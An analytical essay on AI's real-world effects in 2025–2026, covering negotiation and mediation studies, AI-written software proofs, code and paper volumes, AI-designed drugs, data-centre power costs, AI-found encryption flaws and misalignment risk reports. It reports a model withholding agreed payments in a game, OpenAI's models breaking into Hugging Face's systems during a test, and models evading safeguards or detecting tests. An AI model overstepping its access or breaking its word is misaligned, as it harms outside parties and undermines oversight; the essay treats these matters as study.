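They achieved this in different ways. People tended to offer one chip for one chip. GPT-4o made generous offers, sometimes giving up to five chips for one, and other copies of GPT-4o usually accepted. A tougher opponent could exploit such an agent, but the study never put people and AI in the same group, so it didn't test whether people would. Both AI models in the study date from 2024.

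A program written for the game estimated the other players' values from their replies and captured 74–80% of the gains. People and general-purpose AI could therefore have done better through better calculation alone. Some of the remaining gains may be unattainable for any bargainer because the players' values were secret.

AI may also help people deal with each other. In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes* (Hale and Gratch, 2026), 164 people each played an online seller in a dispute over a basketball jersey. The buyer, played by GPT-4o, believed the seller had sent the wrong jersey and wanted a refund, and each had left the other a bad review. Each pair had no mediator, a human mediator recruited online, or an AI mediator that ran on GPT-5 models. The AI mediators reduced negative emotion significantly more than the human ones and suggested more trade-offs, such as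 a refund in return for removing a review.

The evidence that the AI mediators also increased joint gains was weaker. Their advantage over people seemed larger in disputes with more to gain from such swaps, but the result fell short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The human mediators were novices, so the study doesn't show how AI compares with professionals. The mediators could also see what each side had said it wanted most, which people in real disputes often hide.

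### The Habermas Machine

The best-known study of AI mediation, *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024), tested a system called the Habermas Machine on 5,734 participants. Members of a small group each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts possible group statements, perhaps 32. Another predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system uses these rankings in a simulated election to choose a winner. The members criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

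Participants preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators and rated them clearer and less biased. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports a modest lead, with just over 56% preferring the AI's statements. The AI had a larger advantage in speed, taking seconds while human mediators took several minutes. Participants' views also moved closer together, and the main findings held in a virtual citizens' assembly that represented the UK population.

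*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), by members of the original team, examines whether AI could ease a three-way trade-off between wide participation, careful discussion and an equal say for everyone. A national vote gives many people an equal say but involves little discussion, while a citizens' assembly has discussion but few members. The Habermas Machine's first statements gave people an equal say, weighting majority and minority views in proportion to their numbers, but its revised statements gave minorities more weight than that. Some people would consider the extra weight a fault and others a protection. The designers can adjust the voting rule either way, but they can't satisfy both groups with the same rule.

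Human attention is now the binding constraint on participation. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that AI can combine thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. One question took each participant about 15 minutes, so 10,000 people would spend 2,500 hours on it. *Habermolt* explores letting AI representatives deliberate for people, which would save that time but leave less of the discussion to them.

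A more basic criticism is that agreement may be the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports an argument by Volpe that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with Habermas's ideal of discussion, in which people freely work out their own views. Endorsing a statement also requires no sacrifice, so residents who agree on a paragraph about clean water may still disagree about who should pay for the pipes.

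### What better models could fix

These experiments can show cause and effect. CT-Bench changes only the contract, and *Who Should Know What?* changes mainly what the agents know, so those changes probably explain the differences in results. But only a few dollars or points are at stake, and the researchers usually tell each agent exactly what everything is worth to its owner, which real owners may not know themselves. In the jersey dispute, people ranked what they wanted before and after the quarrel, and the two rankings had a correlation of only 0.58. An agent that pursued the first ranking might disappoint someone who had since come to care more about an apology.

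Better models should make fewer simple mistakes, such as accepting a loss, forgetting to plan for spoiled food or treating an incomplete contract as a reason to stop trading. Fixing these would help at least one side and often both. Many of the models in the older studies are well behind the best ones now available, so their scores probably understate what AI negotiators can do.

Greater skill won't necessarily stop an agent from overreaching or breaking its word. In the catering game, GPT-5.6 Sol was the best of the three models at protecting itself as a caterer, losing nothing to customers who never paid. Claude Opus 5 lost about $20 a game to such customers before it gave up on them. But GPT-5.6 Sol also withheld payment most often when it was the customer. Both behaviors are sensible ways to make money under the game's rules.

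Changing the rules could help more. If a third party held the customer's last payment until the food arrived, even a completely selfish customer would gain nothing by trying to withhold it. Somebody would have to judge whether the caterer had delivered what it promised, and AI might do that cheaply. In CT-Bench, the AI judge wrongly approved only 3 of 1,155 moves, although checking a move on a board is easier than judging a complaint about food.

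## What AI in use has eased and where the costs went

In a laboratory game, the players bear all the burdens, but when companies use AI, some fall on outsiders, such as the volunteers who check its output or the households that share a power grid with its data centres.

### Proofs about software

Programmers have long had to choose between assurance and effort. Testing takes little effort, but it covers only the inputs that somebody tries. A program that reads eight bytes has $2^{64}$ possible inputs, and a machine that tried a million a second would need about 585,000 years to try them all. *Formal verification* proves something about all the inputs at once. Somebody writes a specification, which is a precise statement of what the program should do, and then a proof that the code meets it. A small program called a proof checker checks each step of the proof.

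Proving a program correct has usually taken far more work than writing it. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). At that rate, one person verifies about 435 lines a year, which is too slow for almost any project.

In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reported that its AI model Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, packages of free code that other programs build on. Anthropic and a company called Theorem did the work in a few weeks. The libraries came from a Google project that runs fuzz tests, which feed a program many generated inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude turned each test into a theorem that no input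 up to a certain size can crash the program, and then proved the theorem. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs to Verify 123 Open Source*, puts the total length of the proofs at 180 million lines, which is 900 times the length of the seL4 proof.

It was acceptable for Claude to make mistakes along the way. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) had argued that proofs suit language models unusually well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and makes the AI try again. He would even prefer AI-written code with a proof to handwritten code without one.

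Claude's proofs establish less than the seL4 proof, which shows that the program does what its specification requires. They show only that a program finishes without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs cover only 239 places where a test enters the libraries, inputs under 64 megabytes, and programs that do one thing at a time on a mathematical model of Linux and of a RISC-V chip. Most personal computers and servers use x86 chips, which are harder to model. Leip's *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (2026) describes how a security company has since proved similar things about one x86 program.

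A program can also be wrong without crashing. For example, a bank's software might accept a transfer of minus $100, which takes money out of the recipient's account, and keep running normally. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that such faults break the unwritten rules of a particular program and rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. Claude could apply the "no crash" rule 239 times because it means the same thing for every program, but somebody has to write down the bank's own rules before anyone can prove that the software follows them.

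Much of the remaining effort therefore goes into the specification, as Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec*. They work for a verification company that sells this kind of help, but the point is easy to confirm. A sorting program that always returns an empty list meets the specification "the output is in increasing order". The specification also needs to require that the output contain the same items as the input, and with more complicated programs there are many more chances to leave something out. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about the field but isn't very confident in a system just because somebody says they have verified it. In February, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) described five vulnerabilities in the libraries of Cryspen, a company known for verified cryptography, and Cryspen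 accused its critics of acting in bad faith.

Testing the mathematical model before proving anything about it can catch such gaps. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), AI agents translated functions from CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code, into a language for writing proofs. The agents compared each translation with the real program on tens of thousands of inputs, and a second agent had to approve the work. The project has covered 16% of CPython so far and produced 418 bug reports. About 55 of the bugs can crash the program or corrupt its memory.

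Open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers, then have to deal with the reports. Anthropic notes on its public dashboard of findings that maintainers now receive more security reports than before, so its staff consider a project's workload before sending another. curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, stopped paying for bug reports in January 2026 after AI-written reports of imaginary bugs had flooded its small team. A report is much quicker to check if it includes an input that crashes the program, because the maintainer can run the program on that input.

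AI does seem to have reduced the effort needed for a given level of assurance against crashes. Users of those libraries get a guarantee that would previously have taken too much effort to provide. So far, the change has mainly hurt some overworked maintainers.

### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic's engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per person per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's October securities filing. Claude wrote more than 90% of the code in September, while engineers increasingly directed and reviewed its work.

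Lines of code are a poor measure of output because code is closer to a burden than to a product. A program with twice as many lines doesn't do twice as much, and engineers often improve one by deleting lines. A line count also includes experiments nobody uses again. Writing code is also only one of an engineer's tasks, so the others can limit output. If writing code took 30% of the working day and the other tasks took as long as before, making it instant would raise output by only about 43%.

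Checking is one of those other tasks. Suppose an engineer in 2024 spent an hour a day reading a colleague's code. At 45 times the volume, the engineer has 80 seconds for the amount of code that used to get an hour. Either AI now does most of the checking too, or the company releases code that nobody has read as carefully. Relying on AI may be fine, especially if it can prove things about the code. Releasing code with less careful checking would shift the burden to the users who run into the faults and the engineers who have to repair them later.

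Hansen (2026) believes the second is happening across the industry. In *To save software engineering from LLMs, we need a mainstream verifiable language*, he writes that software quality is "nose-diving" because programmers now use language models to repeat their old sloppy habits faster. His essay is a polemic for verified code, and it doesn't establish how much of the decline, if there is one, comes from AI.

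The extra code was still of some use, and research at Anthropic has probably become considerably faster, though by much less than 45 times. METR had access to extensive non-public data from Anthropic when it assessed how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that by mid-July the company's models had crossed its early-warning threshold for this kind of risk.

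### More papers than anyone can check

Scientists have run into the same problem with text. They post papers on the free server arXiv before journals have reviewed them, and moderators check that each one is genuine research in the right category. A server like this has to trade openness against the quality of what it posts. Writing a paper used to take weeks, which kept the number of submissions manageable without an enforced limit.

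AI has made scientific papers much easier to write. Kusumegi and colleagues, in Science in December 2025, estimated that scientists who adopted language models went on to post about a third more papers on arXiv. The increase was largest among researchers in Asia, many of whom had been struggling to write in a foreign language. The scientists benefited, and so did anyone who wanted to read their results. But readers can no longer treat polished prose as a sign of careful work. Among papers that probably had AI help, more elaborate writing was associated with a lower chance of publication.

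Monthly submissions to arXiv roughly doubled in two years, reaching 40,363 in September 2026, and moderators complained of "thin papers of narrow scope". If moderators spent five minutes on each paper (an invented figure), September's submissions took about 3,400 hours, up from about 1,700 two years earlier. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, which it called a stopgap.

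The limit moved part of the burden from moderators to productive scientists. Somebody who has three good papers in a month now has to delay one, and a rival may publish the same result in the meantime. The limit did not reduce total submissions, at least at first. Times Higher Education reported 42,152 submissions in October, which must have come from at least 21,000 submitters if everyone kept to the limit. Five co-authors who take turns to submit can still post ten papers a month.

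A fee would have the same drawback as a charge for job applications, since scientists in poor countries could least afford it. AI moderators could read everything and may well be the best answer, but authors would soon learn to write what the moderators approve. Even perfect moderation would leave scientists with far more good papers than they have time to read. They could ask AI for summaries, as many presumably do already, but they would then have to rely on the summary instead of the paper.

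### Drugs that reach trials sooner

In drug development, AI has saved time mainly before human trials. Insilico Medicine, a company that designs drugs with AI, reports that between 2021 and 2024 it took about 13 months on average to go from starting a project to having a candidate drug ready for safety studies. Companies usually take two and a half to four years.

One of its drugs, rentosertib, is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years of diagnosis. AI both chose the protein that the drug blocks and designed the molecule. In June 2025, Xu and colleagues published a 71-patient trial of the drug in Nature Medicine. Over 12 weeks, the amount of air that patients could breathe out rose by an average of 98 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by an average of 20 millilitres on a placebo.

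The result is encouraging, but the highest-dose group had only 18 patients. By the rule of thumb that a trial needs $16/d^2$ patients per group, 18 can reliably detect only effects with

$$d \geq \sqrt{\frac{16}{18}} \approx 0.94$$

which would be a very powerful drug. The trial's main purpose was to check safety, and some patients stopped treatment because of liver problems or diarrhoea. Larger and longer trials have to establish whether rentosertib slows the disease or extends lives.

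Another drug, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis called zasocitinib, has gone further. It came from a search that combined machine learning with simulations of molecular physics, so how much credit AI deserves is debatable. In December 2025 Takeda, which owns the drug, announced that it had beaten a placebo in two Phase 3 trials, the large final trials before a company applies for approval. More than half of the patients taking it had at least 90% less disease after 16 weeks.

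Other candidates failed in trials, as drugs often do. The company Recursion used AI to analyse images of cells and quickly picked out an existing compound, REC-994, for a disease that causes abnormal blood vessels in the brain. Early scans from a year-long trial hinted at a benefit, but longer follow-up did not confirm it. Recursion abandoned the drug in May 2025, after patients had spent more than a year on it.

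In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues counted the drugs' successes and failures up to the end of 2023. Of the 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed Phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, compared with about half of drugs historically. In Phase 2, where drugs first have to show that they work, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is close to the historical rate. With so few drugs, that result is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 12% to 74%.

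If only the Phase 1 improvement is real, it is still worth having. Between 2011 and 2020, according to the trade association BIO, the chances of passing the three phases and then winning approval multiplied to

$$0.52 \times 0.289 \times 0.578 \times 0.906 \approx 7.9\%$$

Replacing the first figure with 21/24 raises the total to about 13%. Companies would then need to put three drugs into trials for every five they needed before. But some of the early AI drugs targeted proteins that researchers already understood well, which makes safety easier to achieve, so the improvement may not last.

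Neither gain makes a trial shorter. BIO found that drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from Phase 1 to approval. If discovery takes about three years before that, cutting it to one year shortens the whole process from about 13.5 years to 11.5, and eliminating it would still leave 10.5.

Amodei's forecast of 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 implies progress about ten times faster. The forecast period starts when powerful AI arrives, so today's trials can't refute it. But at the current pace, an average drug that entered Phase 1 at the start of that period would still not be approved ten years later. To develop each drug ten times faster, AI would have to cut the whole 13.5-year process to about 16 months. Pfizer and BioNTech went from the genome of the Covid virus to an authorised vaccine in 11 months, but Covid was spreading widely, so the trial produced results quickly, and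 governments had promised to buy the vaccine.

AI could also speed up progress without making any single drug arrive sooner. Putting ten times as many good drugs into trials would lead, a decade later, to ten times as many approvals a year. Hospitals would need far more staff and volunteers for these trials, and if the success rate in Phase 2 stayed the same, ten times as many patients would take drugs that don't work. So far, the evidence supports Amodei on speed of discovery and perhaps on safety, but not on the step that holds most drugs back.

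### Electricity per answer and in total

The energy used to produce a single AI answer has fallen quickly. Google reported in August 2025 that a typical text question to its Gemini models used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as nine seconds of television, and that this had fallen 33-fold in a year. Yet Google's data centres used 27% more electricity in 2024 than in 2023. People asked more questions and gave AI larger tasks, partly because of the rebound effect.

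More efficient equipment kept US data centres' electricity use at roughly 60 terawatt-hours a year from 2014 to 2016 despite a growing workload, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's report to Congress. By 2023, as companies installed the power-intensive chips that run AI, use had reached 176 terawatt-hours, or 4.4% of the country's electricity. The laboratory projected between 325 and 580 terawatt-hours for 2028.

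World figures are less certain. The International Energy Agency estimated that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world's total, and projected that they would use 945 in 2030. Rice University cited a figure of 788 for 2025. A single year's growth can't explain the difference, so the two estimates probably count different things.

Some of the cost falls on people who share a grid with data centres. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, holds auctions to ensure that enough power stations are available at peak demand. Its independent market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres added $9.3 billion to the cost of the auction for the year from June 2025. PJM serves 67 million people, so this is about $140 each, although businesses pay part of it. Households pay whether or not they use AI, and the owners of existing power stations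 earn more because capacity is scarce.

This cost shifting results from rules that regulators can change without any improvement in AI. In July 2025, Ohio's regulator ordered new large data centres served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they request, even if they use less. Connection requests then fell from 30 gigawatts to 13. Developers had apparently been reserving a lot of capacity they were not sure they needed, which risked leaving other customers to pay for unused lines.

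The electricity can save users hours of work, and they may gain far more than their neighbours lose. But unless the users compensate those neighbours, the change is not a Pareto improvement.

### Weaknesses in encryption

An AI that is good at breaking cryptographic methods can help both defenders and attackers. Cryptographers trust a method only after many capable people have tried and failed to break it, so the AI can make the methods that survive its attempts more trustworthy, but it can also break methods that people are using.

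Whether finding a cryptographic weakness does more good than harm depends heavily on when it is found. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack that greatly weakens HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures, and an improved attack on a simplified version of AES, a standard cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The flaw in HAWK disappointed its designers, but finding it now could spare everyone else from adopting HAWK and then having to replace it. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green as saying there "could not be a better time" for AI to get good at this, because the world is already moving to post-quantum methods, which are meant to withstand quantum computers.

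On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses lie in the mathematics and have always existed, but AI created the knowledge of how to exploit them. The companies wrote that the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the official American post-quantum standards. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, concluded that no catastrophe was imminent.

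Officials had sounded more worried three days earlier. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency, in its own notice, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but that it and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat in a joint statement.

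The companies did not name the affected methods or publish how they found the flaws. Publishing would have helped defenders see what to replace, but it would also have shown attackers what to target. Secrecy protects people for a while, but a hospital that doesn't know which of its systems are vulnerable has to assume that any of the older ones might be. Outside experts also can't check the findings. Such claims can be hard to check even with full details, as Cryptography Engineering (2026) explained after the July results. Anyone could run the attack on a weaker version of HAWK and watch it recover the key, but only experts could confirm that the theorem behind the AES result meant what it appeared to mean.

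Switching to new methods does not protect messages that somebody has already recorded. Let $x$ be the number of years for which messages have to stay secret, $y$ the years an organisation needs to switch, and $z$ the years until an attacker can break the old method. If the attacker has been recording for long enough, the organisation loses

$$x + y - z$$

years' worth of messages, as long as that number is positive. For records that must stay secret for ten years:

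| Years to switch ($y$) | Years until an attack ($z$) | Years of messages exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 12 |
| 1 | 3 | 8 |

In this example, AI brings the attack forward by five years. Even if the organisation then switches in one year, it exposes more messages than it would have at its original pace without the AI. This harms the people the messages are about, who had no part in these decisions.

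Some organisations can hurry more easily than others. Anthropic and OpenAI have brought the deadline for their own switch forward from several years away to the first half of 2027. A water company with decades-old control equipment may have no engineers who could make the switch that quickly. In August, those two companies and more than 100 others had already warned in an open letter that organisations had only months to prepare for attacks using AI, and Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) mentions hospitals and water treatment plants among the likely targets. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that the signatories expected companies to keep building models that are good at both attack and defence.

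Anthropic has argued that defenders should win in the long run. When fuzz testing was new, people worried that it would mostly help attackers, but it is now an essential part of defence. Attackers might still gain first if AI companies release their models carelessly. The long-run prediction seems right for software, where a defender can repair a flaw and send out the new version. The balance will probably shift towards defenders more slowly for equipment that nobody updates, and it can't shift for secrets that have already leaked. Hostile governments might also have found the same flaws as the AI labs and told nobody. If so, the labs did the public a great service by finding them, but it would be very hard to know whether this had happened.

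### Low risk because of limited ability

The most attractive version of the strong claim is that AI could become far more capable without becoming more dangerous. In an assessment published in August 2026, which covers its models up to July, Anthropic considered, among other questions, whether a model with harmful aims of its own might cause a catastrophe. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low" since its previous report.

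METR reviewed this part of the assessment in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low, but mainly because they thought the models were not capable enough to do such harm. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and its training of the models to behave well. They called Anthropic's case "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and based only on a fuller version of the company's report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither.

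Why the risk is low matters a great deal for what happens next. As a rough model, the chance of a catastrophe is the chance that a system could cause one if nothing stopped it, times the chance that it would try, times the chance that the safeguards would fail. The figures below are invented.

| | Could do it | Would try | Safeguards fail | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited model | 1% | 10% | 50% | 0.05% |
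| Capable model, nothing else changed | 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.5% |
| Capable model, better training and safeguards | 50% | 1% | 10% | 0.05% |

Raising the first number removes the company's protection if a low first number was what kept the risk down, but not if good training or strong safeguards did. In the example, the other two numbers together have to improve fifty-fold to keep the risk where it was. They may instead get worse as the system becomes more capable, because it gets better at evading safeguards and at noticing when it is being tested. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists both sudden changes in ability as models grow and undetected awareness of tests among the limitations of its argument.

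None of this proves that capability and safety must conflict. More capable AI can help researchers build safeguards, and verified software is harder for any intruder to break into, including an AI. But verification requires a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for "has no harmful aims". If researchers did make the fifty-fold improvement, they would also need to measure it, and Jurkovic and colleagues found that the company's methods were weakest at measurement. The low risk of July 2026 is therefore good news about those models but very little evidence that a much stronger model would be as safe.

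Outsiders have already suffered some of the harm from mistakes. In July, during a test, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other people's AI models. OpenAI later admitted that it could have reacted sooner.

### Missing comparisons

It is hard to tell how much of this AI caused, because nobody can observe the same year without AI. Submissions to arXiv were growing before language models existed, and American electricity bills also depend on gas prices and ageing power lines. An experiment is the best available way to isolate AI's effect. In 2025, METR gave 16 experienced programmers 246 tasks and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each. The programmers believed afterwards that AI had made them about 20% faster, but they had taken 19% longer with it. The 19% is now only of historical interest, because the tools of early 2025 were much weaker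 than today's. The gap between belief and measurement is still a good reason to distrust anyone's impression of their own productivity, and the 45-fold figure does not come from a comparable experiment.

Many of the numbers also come from companies with a commercial interest in them. Anthropic supplied the figures on its proofs, its code and its models' risks in the months around its stock market debut. False statements in securities filings are illegal, so its engineers very probably produce 45 times as much code. But the company chose to count code rather than, say, the hours its customers lost to faults. The problem is worse in cryptography, where secrecy prevents outsiders from seeing what the companies counted.

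Some of these questions will take years to answer. The damage to the ozone layer took more than 40 years to discover, and most of these uses of AI are less than three years old. Benefits can also be slow to appear, since a drug that AI designed this year may not reach patients until the late 2030s. The proofs are among the uses that researchers could check soonest, by counting the crashes reported over the next few years in the 123 libraries and in the hundreds of others in Google's testing project. They would have to allow for Claude's failure to prove some of its targets safe, since those may have had the most hidden bugs.
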